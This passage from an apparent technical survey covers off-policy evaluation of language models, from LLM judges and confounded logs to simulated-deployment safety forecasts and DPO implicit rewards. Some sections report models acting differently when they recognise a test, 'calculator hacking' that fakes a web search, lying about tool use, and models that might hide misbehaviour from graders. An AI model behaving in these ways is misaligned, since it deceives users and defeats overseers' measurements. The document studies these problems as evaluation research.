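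A simpler explanation for the judge's error on its own code is that it could barely tell working code from broken code. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the error to self-preference. But if a judge could not tell the two apart at all, its calibrated scores would give every policy GPT-4o's pass rate. It would then overrate GPT-4o-mini by 6.5 points, which is the gap between the two models' pass rates and exactly the size of the error. This judge passed correct programs only 5 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. The faulty-code policy fits the same explanation, since its pass rate was 31 points below GPT-4o's and the map overrated it by 28. To show self-preference, the experiment would need to compare the judge's scores for its own code with its scores for equally good code from another model.

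The same problem affects the evidence that calibration helps on code. The reported errors cover only the two GPT-4o variants, whose pass rates were almost the same as the original model's. The table's last column gives the error expected from ignoring the judge and reporting the original model's pass rate among the labelled programs, assuming these were a random subset of the 974.

| Labels | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores | Original model's pass rate |
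|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| 97 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 244 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 487 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 974 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With 97 or more labels, the calibrated judge did no better than this constant. The experiment shows that calibration removed an offset, but it doesn't show that the calibrated judge could detect a difference between two models.

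### Ranked lists from a fixed menu

Bhargava and colleagues obtained much better results from reweighting in an earlier study, which used a different kind of log. For each prompt, a policy ranks K responses from that prompt's fixed menu of L responses, and a person reorders the list. The policy's value is the probability that its first choice is also the person's.

The policy draws the list one response at a time without replacement, in proportion to its probabilities. Ordinary importance weights depend on the exact order of each logged list. But if the person's choice depends only on which responses are in the list, that order is irrelevant to the feedback. Bhargava and colleagues therefore weight the set of responses:

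V_set = (1/n) × Σ [ν(S_i | x_i) / ν0(S_i | x_i)] × π(a_i | S_i, x_i).

Here S_i is the set of responses that the person saw, and ν and ν0 are the probabilities that the target and logging policies would show that set, in any order. The person preferred response a_i, and the last factor is the probability that the target policy would rank a_i first among the responses in S_i. Using this probability instead of a yes-or-no record of whether the logging policy's first choice matched the person's removes another source of noise.

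In the three-response example with K = 2, suppose the person sees A and C and prefers C. The target policy would rank C above A with probability 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71, and the set has a weight of 2.1. Weighting sets instead of ordered lists raises the effective sample size only from 9 to 10 percent. With K = 3, the person always sees all three responses, so there is only one possible set. Its weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 100 percent, while weighting ordered lists still gives 9 percent.

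The main advantage therefore comes from showing people most of the candidate responses. Seven responses can form 42 ordered lists of two but only 21 unordered sets, 840 lists of four but 35 sets, and 5,040 lists of seven but one set. When all seven are shown, no feedback is missing, because the person has compared every response that either policy could choose.

The method works only if readers ignore the order of the list. Readers who favour whatever comes first would bias the estimate, because the logging policy chose the order.

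### Results with seven responses

Bhargava and colleagues first tested the estimators on simulated problems with seven responses, usually with 3,000 logged lists, and evaluated five policies in each of 50 runs. When the reward model had the right form, a doubly robust estimator with set weights had the lowest error. Weights on ordered lists did worst when the list contained all seven responses. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made the direct method less accurate than importance sampling but affected the doubly robust estimators less. The doubly robust estimator with set weights was always among the best at ranking policies.

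The next test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular language models. Phi-3 was the logging policy, and the target policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3, up to Llama 3 alone. For lists of more than two responses, importance sampling with set weights was the most accurate, ahead of both doubly robust estimators. Ordered-list weights were the least accurate at every list length. The doubly robust estimators may have been less accurate because the reward model had to learn 768 coefficients from 500 ranked lists.

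The direct method did well with lists of two mainly because the true reward was close to 0.5 for most prompts. People were about equally likely to prefer either of the two best responses, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was accurate, while importance weights only added variance. As in the code experiment, the direct method's good score here is not evidence that it can detect differences between policies.

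### Why the two studies disagree about reweighting

In Bhargava and colleagues' Nectar test, the two models' probabilities determined only how each would choose among seven existing texts, and Llama 3 did not generate any responses. The logging policy could therefore choose any response that the target could, and a person shown a long list saw most of the seven. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, each log contains one response out of an enormous number of possible texts, and the new model would almost never have written the same one. Set weights would not have helped there, because with only one response per prompt they are the same as ordinary importance weights.

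The Nectar result also estimates only how well Llama 3 would select from the seven texts, while a developer would usually want to know how good its own answers would be. Using a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee good overlap. If two 200-token texts differ in average log probability by 0.1 nats per token, one is about 500 million times as likely as the other. A policy built from whole-text probabilities could then choose the same response almost every time, and the weights would still be extreme if two models gave the highest probability to different responses.

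Neither study tested the estimators against human ratings of the new model's responses. One used Nectar, whose rankings came from GPT-4, and Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 for the ground truth. Their judge came from the same company as GPT-5 and followed the same scoring instructions, so if both models overrate a confident tone, for instance, that error won't appear in the residuals. Their calibration map might also transfer less well between policies if the labels came from people. Xiang and colleagues did use human preferences in the more recent comparison described in the previous section, but with only four target policies. Importance sampling was again the least accurate method.

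### Newer tests with sequences of decisions

Even with few actions, the weights can become very large when a policy makes many decisions in sequence. Pei and colleagues evaluate sepsis treatment with a doubly robust estimator over five actions. If doctors chose among the five at random, a policy that always took the same action could have a weight of 5 after one decision and almost 10 million after ten. Pei and colleagues restrict the target policy to keep some overlap with the doctors' choices, clip the logarithm of the weights, and repeat the analysis without clipping. Because hospital records don't include the probability of each choice, Pei and colleagues estimate it with a model fitted to past treatment, and errors in that model also affect the weights.

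For software agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* replaces the weights with a simulator learned from logged sessions. The agent chooses an action, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and this repeats until the session ends. A second learned model predicts the rewards, and the estimate is the average over many simulated sessions. This is a direct method, and errors in the simulator can accumulate from step to step. The method ranked policies better than the classical estimators on several agent tasks.

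The design could introduce bias, however, because the simulator favours observations that lead to futures in which the agent's own actions are likely. In reality, once the history and the latest action are fixed, a website's next page doesn't depend on which agent is visiting. An agent could therefore score well partly because the simulated environment is skewed towards its policy. The skew arises because the method leaves the logging policy's probabilities out of the importance ratio. With those probabilities included, the factor that weights the observations would equal 1 for all of them.

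## Production logs: users who choose their model, and conversations shaped by the old one

In the benchmarks described so far, every policy answered the same prompts and the evaluator decided which responses to score. In production, users often choose their own model, which can bias the ratings. Their messages also reply to the old model's previous answers, so long conversations can bias the contexts in which an evaluator tests the new model.

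### When users choose the model

Logs are confounded if a user's traits affect both which model they pick and how they rate its responses. *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis, gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries more favourably.

Suppose half of all readers prefer short summaries and half prefer long ones, and nine in ten choose the model that suits them.

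| | Short-summary model | Long-summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from readers who prefer short summaries | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rating from readers who prefer long summaries | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| True value over all readers | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average in the logs | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Both logged averages are too high, because few people rate a model they dislike, and the ranking is wrong. More logs would not help.

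Importance weights don't solve the problem either. They correct for how often each model writes a response, but here the average rating attached to the response is wrong. A reward model fitted to these logs would predict 0.84 for short summaries. Its residuals would average zero for every response, so a doubly robust correction would also average zero. All the earlier formulas require the logged labels for a response to average out to r(x, y), the mean rating over the whole population of users.

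If the logs recorded each reader's taste, the evaluator could average the ratings within each taste group and weight the groups equally, which gives the correct 0.60 and 0.70. Confounding is difficult to correct when the logs omit the trait that causes it.

### Adding a small randomised experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their models, a small experiment in which chance picks the model, and a replay that runs each candidate model on stored prompts. The evaluator fits a reward model r* to the ratings from the experiment and then computes

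V(π) = E[ r*(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompts and y from a replay of π on x.

This is the direct method with a reward model that self-selection can't bias. In the example, the experiment would assign each kind of reader to each model equally often, so short summaries would average 0.60.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay are enough to recover a model's value, however confounded the logs are. The proof needs five assumptions:

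- In the experiment, chance alone decides which model a user gets.
- The replay produces responses with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and every response it can produce could also have occurred in the experiment.
- A given user would rate a given response the same way in the logs, in the experiment and after deployment.
- Users' hidden traits affect the response only through the recorded prompt and the choice of model.
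- The experiment's prompts come from the population that the evaluator cares about.

They also assume that the model affects the rating only through its response. Users would violate this assumption if they marked down a slow model for the delay or rated a famous one highly for its name. The assumption about hidden traits fails if an assistant draws on memories of earlier chats that the evaluator did not store. It also generally fails in multi-turn conversations, so the theorem covers only single responses.

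The theorem also covers only models in the experiment. For those models, the plain average of the randomised ratings is already an unbiased estimate. Replay makes the estimates more precise because ratings of one model's responses help estimate the others. It also lets the evaluator predict which model suits a particular prompt. For a model built after the experiment, the evaluator must still assume that the reward model generalises to its responses.

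The logs can then reduce the estimation error. For example, an evaluator can fit a reward model to the logs and use the experiment to correct it, or pool the two datasets, weighting them so that the fitted model predicts the experimental ratings well. A more cautious option is to use the logs only to learn a small set of features, then fit a reward model on those features to the experimental ratings.

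### Tests on summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis tested these options on 20 systems' summaries of 48 difficult news articles, scored by a language model. They simulated the log and the experiment by resampling these scores for four invented types of reader. They measured regret, the average reward lost by choosing the system with the highest estimate for each article. The table shows how much each method's regret exceeded the best method's, averaged over 48 combinations of settings.

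| How the reward model uses the data | Excess regret |
|---|---|
| Pools the logs and the experiment | 4.8% |
| Logs only | 7.9% |
| Fit to the logs, corrected with the experiment | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 8.8% |
| Fit to the logs, corrected with both | 24.0% |
| Features from the logs, rewards from the experiment | 77.6% |

Choosing a system from the confounded logs alone worked about as well as choosing from the experiment, so confounding did little harm here. The differences among the top methods are hard to separate from noise. The experiment-only method ignores the logs, yet with 20 experimental ratings its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logs and 0.0140 in the runs with 20,000. Using the logs reduced regret by 0.002 to 0.004 in the same runs, which is about the size of that 0.003 gap.

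The methods rank differently when the goal is to estimate each system's average value. With 20,000 logs and 100 to 800 experimental ratings, taking only features from the logs gave the lowest error, 0.020, although this method was the worst at choosing a system for each article. The error was 0.048 for both the logs alone and the pooled method, and 0.084 for the experiment alone.

A doubly robust correction can also use the experimental ratings. Because the experiment chose among 20 systems at random, each rating has a weight of 20 for the system that produced the summary and zero for the others, regardless of the text's length. The weights are bounded, but 100 ratings provide only about five per system. For the reward model fitted only to the logs, which was biased, the correction reduced the error from 0.048 to 0.046 with 100 ratings and to 0.031 with 800. For the model fitted only to the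 experiment, it mostly added noise, raising the error from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 ratings.

The reward in the coding test combined whether a patch fixed a software issue with the patch's size, locality and focus on the issue. Features learned from the logs helped when the reward depended mainly on the last three qualities, but methods that used the logged outcomes did better once the weight on a successful fix passed about 0.25. The features explained 35 percent of the variation in the reward when fix success had no weight, and 8 percent when it had full weight. An evaluator should therefore check that the features predict the reward before relying on them. Because the logs and experiments were simulated, neither test shows how strong confounding is in a real product.

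Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that language models generate text partly at random, so their ordinary use already produces small experiments. They propose storing with each response an alternative that the user could have received, along with its probability relative to the response shown. Because the choice between the two was random, users' hidden traits can't explain which one they saw.

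Comparing many such pairs can show, for instance, whether factual answers raise engagement. In ordinary logs, factual answers might appear to raise engagement only because people with homework questions are more engaged and also get more facts. The method estimates the effect of a feature as the current model produces it. That estimate could guide a change to a system prompt but does not give the value of a new model.

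### Conversations that contain the old model's turns

By the time a user sends a fourth message, the stored conversation contains three answers from the old model. The new model would have answered differently, and the user would have replied differently. The contexts are therefore off-policy as well as the responses. Let h be everything in the conversation before the next response. A replay on stored conversations estimates

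E[ r(h, y) ], with h drawn from the old model's conversations and y from π(· | h),

whereas the deployed model's average reward depends on the conversations that π itself would lead to.

Suppose the new model's second answer gets a reward of 0.9 if the first answer was good and 0.5 if it was bad, because a bad first answer leaves the user confused or annoyed. The old model's first answer is good 60 percent of the time, and the new model's is good 90 percent of the time. Replaying the new model on the old model's conversations gives an average second-answer reward of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, but in its own conversations the new model would average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Replay can also overestimate the new model's reward if the new model imitates the old model's good answers.

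Only the user's first message is unaffected by the old model. Importance weights could in principle correct the later contexts. If users react only to the text in front of them, the probabilities of their messages cancel. The ratios for all the earlier answers still multiply, so the weights become unusable in long conversations, as they do for long responses.

### Simulating a deployment before release

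OpenAI accepts the old contexts and measures how much error they cause. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, and keep everything up to each message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a language model grader label that response for each type of misbehaviour.
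4. Use the share of flagged responses as the forecast.

This is the direct method on a large scale, with the grader as the reward model and a misbehaviour rate as the value. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. It left out business customers, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with file attachments. Simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

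Another advantage of real conversations over test prompts is that a model is less likely to take them for a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and the evaluator is then scoring a different policy from the one users will meet. When asked to distinguish real conversations from evaluations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as evaluations.

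For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They revised the forecasts in April, after making the simulation more realistic but before looking at the production rates. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their method.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three launches), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

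The simulation was also good at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). "Challenging prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 (54 percent). Three of their six misses were in the extremism category, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so the set predicted no change. Without that category, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Over all the tracked categories, including deceptive behaviour, the simulation predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes correctly.

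A harder baseline to beat assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. The table compares the two forecasts for GPT-5.4, using the published rates in the 20 categories.

| | Simulated deployment | Previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with actual rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Largest error | 21× | 5× |

A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the team's preregistered measure was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better).

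Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation was more accurate than the baseline, a forecast of no change, in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. By definition, the baseline is wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer can't identify them before the release. In the other nine categories, the simulation was more accurate in three. Its practical advantage is that it can warn developers of a rise, which the baseline can't do.

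The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate actually tripled. However, Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that simulation, combined with their automated search for new problems, would have caught the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

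### Separating old contexts from an unrealistic replay

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new model's own, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits exactly:

(5.4 replayed on 5.2's conversations) / (5.4 in production) = [ (5.4 replayed on 5.2's conversations) / (5.4 replayed on its own) ] × [ (5.4 replayed on its own) / (5.4 in production) ],

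where each term is a misbehaviour rate. The two replays use the same model and software, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. A gap between the replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and its production rate comes from the replay environment. The two errors can partly cancel if they go in opposite directions.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the production system, which they have since fixed. A developer can look for this kind of error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known production rate.

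This result is encouraging for the use of old contexts, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are close relatives, and Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a model with very different abilities. The comparison also combines the effect of the old model's answers with changes in what people ask. Those changes may be large, since misbehaviour rates in the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates contributed to this. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing conversations from the most recent traffic.

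Much older conversations still work surprisingly well for ordinary chat. Replaying the models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents as in the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains few agent tasks, so it overlaps little with what agents now do.

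### Errors in the grader

The same graders labelled the simulated responses and the production responses. Agreement between forecast and outcome therefore shows that the conversations and the replay were realistic, but is little evidence that the labels were right. If a grader misses half of all lies, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 could match a measured rate of 100 when the true rate is 200. The direct method's bias is the grader's average error on the new model's responses, which this comparison can't detect because it affects the forecast and the measured rate equally. A new model that concealed its misbehaviour better than the old one would have lower measured rates both before and after release.

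OpenAI had validated the graders for its earlier safety reports. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on seeing the model's intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may not reason so openly.

Low rates make the graders hard to check. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than twice the measured rate of extremist content from GPT-5.4. Reviewers can find these mistakes by reading the flagged responses. Missed cases take much more work to find. If a grader misses 10 per 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged responses to find 10 of them.

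Comparing models from different companies adds the risk that a grader favours models like itself. Sheahan and Carroll had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge WildChat responses from 15 models made by four companies, and concede that it may have been "marking its own homework". Using o3 as the judge gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the agreement does not rule out this bias.

According to OpenAI, the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's current methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

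### Agents and small logs

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. An evaluator can't safely let an unreleased model edit live files or send messages, so the tools' responses have to come from a substitute. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate these responses for about 120,000 stored sessions of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

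A second model then classified sessions as real or simulated. It labelled the simulated session as the real one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with all of them, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. But the simulator and the detector were both based on GPT-5.4, so the detector may miss the simulator's errors. In a more direct check, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions produced misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. The original session is also less useful when the new agent takes different actions, which is another case of the overlap problem.

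The learned simulator in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* does not need live tools or the original code. It ranked agents with an average rank correlation of 0.82 across six test configurations, compared with 0.48 for the best classical estimator. Importance weighting was unlikely to work in these tests because the ratios for whole sessions spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

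The ranking task was narrow, though. Most configurations compared five versions of one agent that took random actions 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. Ranking them by how rarely they acted at random would probably have worked well too. With only five versions to rank, the intervals were wide, and one ran from −0.91 to 1. The study evaluated only the order of the agents, so it doesn't show whether the estimated values were accurate.

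Reweighting is still possible if the evaluator changes only a few discrete choices and leaves the text generator alone. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with 280 rated turns from seven users. Their policies chose whether to use a tool, which one, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. With so few options, at most 0.29 percent of the weights exceeded the limit of 50. The system had not recorded the probabilities of its choices, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from the logs, and anything those estimates omit could confound the results.

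Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304 (interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044. However, always using a tool scored slightly lower on both components reported separately: tool outcomes with engagement (0.229 against 0.328) and user satisfaction (−0.654 against −0.623). Its higher total therefore depends on how the total weights the components for different users.

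The estimates also suggest that constant tool use would lower satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The seven users were spread over four groups, so that figure may be based on one or two people. Ozolcer and Bae do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value, because they weight each turn separately, without accounting for how one answer changes the rest of the conversation.

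## What must stay fixed in the objective

Every estimator described so far assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on which policy wrote it or when it is scored. Their other requirements differ.

Importance sampling needs only stored labels that all follow one criterion. The labels remain usable even if no one can apply that criterion again, for example because the raters have left or the clicks came from a web page that no longer exists. The direct method, however, needs a function that can score unrated responses.

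Doubly robust estimation combines stored labels with a reward model's scores, and both must measure the same thing. Suppose the raters in the three-response example followed an old guideline, under which C earns 0.9, and the reward model correctly predicts a new guideline, under which C earns 0.5. The target policy is worth 0.71 under the old guideline and 0.51 under the new one. With correct weights, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.71, because the correction removes the change of guideline as if it were a prediction error. If the log doesn't contain C, there is no correction and the estimate is 0.51. Which guideline the estimate reflects would therefore depend on how much the log overlaps with the target policy.

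### Rewards that depend on the policy

Importance weights replace the logging policy π0's probabilities with those of the new policy π but leave the logged rewards unchanged. If the reward r_π(x, y) also depends on the policy, the logs contain only r_π0. The estimate then approaches the average of r_π0 over π's responses instead of the average of r_π that the evaluator wanted.

Suppose users rate a good joke 0.9 the first time they hear it and 0.3 after that. The old model knows many jokes, so nearly all the logged ratings are for first hearings. The new model always tells the best one. Importance sampling would estimate its value at 0.9, but a user who asks for ten jokes would rate them 0.36 on average. Adding the earlier jokes to the context makes the reward depend only on prompt and response again, but the two policies then produce different contexts, as they do in long conversations.

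Some objectives depend on the policy in a known way. For example, training objectives often subtract a KL penalty, which changes with the policy's probabilities. An evaluator who can compute those probabilities can estimate the average reward off-policy, calculate the penalty separately, and subtract it.

### What preferences leave open

Many different reward functions can explain the same preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a general test of whether this matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand.

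Bradley–Terry preference probabilities stay the same if every score for a prompt x shifts by the same amount f(x). The shift cancels when two policies answer the same prompts. But it can change the level of a policy's value and the difference between two models tested on different prompts, so preferences alone determine neither. If f is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for the rest, a model tested on 60 percent coding prompts gains 0.6 in average score, while one tested on 40 percent gains 0.4.

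Scale is a separate problem. If the data showed which response people prefer but not how often, any increasing transformation of the reward would fit equally well. These transformations don't change the best response to each prompt, so they don't affect which policy is ideal, but they can change which of two imperfect policies scores higher. Suppose one policy always earns a latent reward of 0.5, and another earns −3 half the time and 4.2 the other half. The second has the higher average, 0.6. After the logistic transformation σ, the first has the higher average, 0.62 compared with 0.52.

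The Bradley–Terry model sets the reward scale from how often people choose each response, with one unit of reward equal to one unit of log-odds. Large gaps are hard to measure this way, even though extreme rewards have the most influence on an average. A gap of 5 means that people choose the better response 99.3 percent of the time, and a gap of 8 means 99.97 percent, so in a thousand comparisons people would choose the worse response about seven times in the first case and probably never in the second.

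Even a perfectly known scale does not settle what to average. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two requirements for an evaluation based on preferences alone. For a single prompt, response and opposing response, it must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's response. It must also weight prompts, responses and opposing responses by how often they occur. They prove that every such evaluation has the form

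E[ h(p) ],

where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a chosen opponent, and h is any strictly increasing function. Leaving p unchanged gives the ordinary win rate. If h converts p to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the result is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's.

The table applies several of these evaluations to the two policies above.

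| Evaluation | Constant policy | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average latent reward | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Win rate against an opponent with reward 0 | 62% | 52% |
| Win rate against an opponent with reward 4 | 3% | 28% |
| Win rate against each other | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The preferences are the same in every row, so an evaluator should choose h and the opponent before seeing any results. The choice matters less for training because, as Zhang and Ranganath show, all of these objectives have the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model.

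The Bradley–Terry model also requires preferences to be consistent. If people prefer one response to a second 60 percent of the time, and the second to a third 70 percent of the time, the model implies that they prefer the first to the third 78 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues argue that real preferences probably violate such rules. For example, no latent reward can produce results in which model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3 and model 3 beats model 1, each in 70 percent of comparisons.

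A win rate against a fixed opponent is still well defined, because each response has some probability of beating that opponent's responses. But if the opponent changes because a developer tests each new release against the previous one, the developer could replace model 1 with model 3, model 3 with model 2, and model 2 with model 1, winning 70 percent of comparisons each time. Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring every policy against the same reference policy, and Bhargava and colleagues avoid it by using an observable probability as the reward.

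### An objective that exists only inside a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training objective, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy πref. The reference is normally the model before preference training. As in the idealised training described earlier, the best unrestricted policy is

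π(y | x) = πref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / πref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from another's. DPO therefore uses β log(π/πref), called the implicit reward, as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts π directly. The objective is then recorded only in how the probabilities under π and πref differ.

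Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of this form, up to a function of the prompt. The proof allows π to be any policy, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the implicit rewards of a network with limited parameters cover only some reward functions. A trained policy's implicit reward may therefore not match people's preferences, even with unlimited data.

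If the reference is also the logging policy, the implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the importance weight. Averaging it over a policy's responses uses no labels beyond those used in training.

### Why a policy outscores its reference

The direct method gives predictable results when the implicit reward of π is the scoring function. For any policy μ, the log ratio splits into two parts:

log(π/πref) = log(μ/πref) − log(μ/π).

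Averaging over μ's responses turns each part into a KL divergence, so μ's score is

β × [ KL(μ‖πref) − KL(μ‖π) ].

Setting μ equal to π gives β KL(π‖πref), which is never negative. Setting μ equal to πref gives −β KL(πref‖π), which is never positive. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for the reference. A policy therefore always scores higher than its reference under its own implicit reward, unless the two are identical.

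In the three-response example, with π0 as the reference, π has an implicit score of 0.96β and π0 has an implicit score of −0.72β. These scores do not depend on the true rewards. If A were worth 0.9 and C 0.4, π would be worse than π0, with a value of 0.56 against 0.80, but both implicit scores would be the same.

Other policies can score higher than π. For example, one that always gives C would score 2.30β. If the KL penalty is also subtracted, π scores exactly zero and any other policy μ scores −β KL(μ‖π), so π is the best policy under its own penalised objective. Any language model, good or bad, is also the best policy when judged by its own implicit reward minus the KL penalty.

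A self-score can still be correct. If π is the best policy for the true reward under the KL penalty, the gap between its score and its reference policy's equals the true difference in value. But only labels on the policies' responses can show whether π meets that condition.

The absolute level of an implicit reward means little, because a response that people liked may have a negative one. *From r to Q* uses the average implicit reward of the reference's responses to explain why the probabilities of the responses people chose often fall during DPO training. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on those chosen responses first. The average implicit reward of the reference's responses then starts at zero and must become negative as π moves away from the reference.

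Some evaluators don't have the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which sets πref to 1 for every response and leaves β log π(y | x) as the reward. A policy's expected reward on its own responses is then −β times its entropy, so a policy that gives only one response to each prompt gets the maximum, which is zero. The substitute also penalises longer responses, because each additional token usually lowers the probability of the whole response.

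### Scores for individual tokens

The implicit reward is a sum of log ratios, one for each token, and it is tempting to read each of them as that token's reward. *From r to Q* works out what they mean. Let s_t be the prompt and the tokens so far, and a_t the next token. A soft Q-value, Q*(s_t, a_t), is the total future reward expected after choosing a_t, adjusted for the KL penalty, if the best policy π* writes the rest. The soft value V*(s_t) combines the Q-values of all possible next tokens:

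V*(s_t) = β log Σ exp( Q*(s_t, a) / β ).

The best policy gives a token the probability exp((Q* − V*) / β), so a language model's raw outputs can serve as Q-values. Combining this with the rule that links each Q-value to the next step gives

β log [ π*(a_t | s_t) / πref(a_t | s_t) ] = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t).

Summing the per-token terms over a response cancels every V* between the start and the end. V* is zero at the end, so the sum is the response's total reward minus V*(s_0). V*(s_0) equals β log Z(x) and depends only on the prompt.

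Suppose a two-token response earns a reward of 1 when it is complete. The soft value is 0.2 at the start and 0.7 after the first token. The tokens' scores are 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which add up to 0.8, the reward minus the starting value. The first token's score depends on π* finishing the response. If a different policy finishes it badly, 0.5 is too high. Only complete responses have scores that don't depend on how a particular policy would continue.

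In one example from the paper, the token scores were low for two deliberate mistakes in a summary, a false salary and a false job title. This suggests that DPO can locate errors from preferences between whole summaries, but one example doesn't show how accurately it does so.

### The same circle with an explicit reward model

DPO still needs a reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the log ratio of the policy π to its reference πref acts as one. If a developer saves a copy of both models, the pair assigns a fixed score to any response, just as a separate network would. It can also score a policy that had no part in its training. A high score shows that the evaluated policy resembles π more than πref, which indicates quality only if DPO moved π in the right direction.

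An explicit reward model r̂ is just as circular for a policy trained to maximise it. Training starts from πref, where the KL penalty is zero. If the penalised objective rises at all, then

E_π[r̂] − E_πref[r̂] > β KL(π‖πref).

The trained policy must therefore outscore its reference, whatever the policy's true quality. When training reaches the exact optimum, the gap between their scores equals the gap under the implicit reward. For evaluation, it matters whether the policy was trained on the scoring function, even when that function is stored in a separate network.

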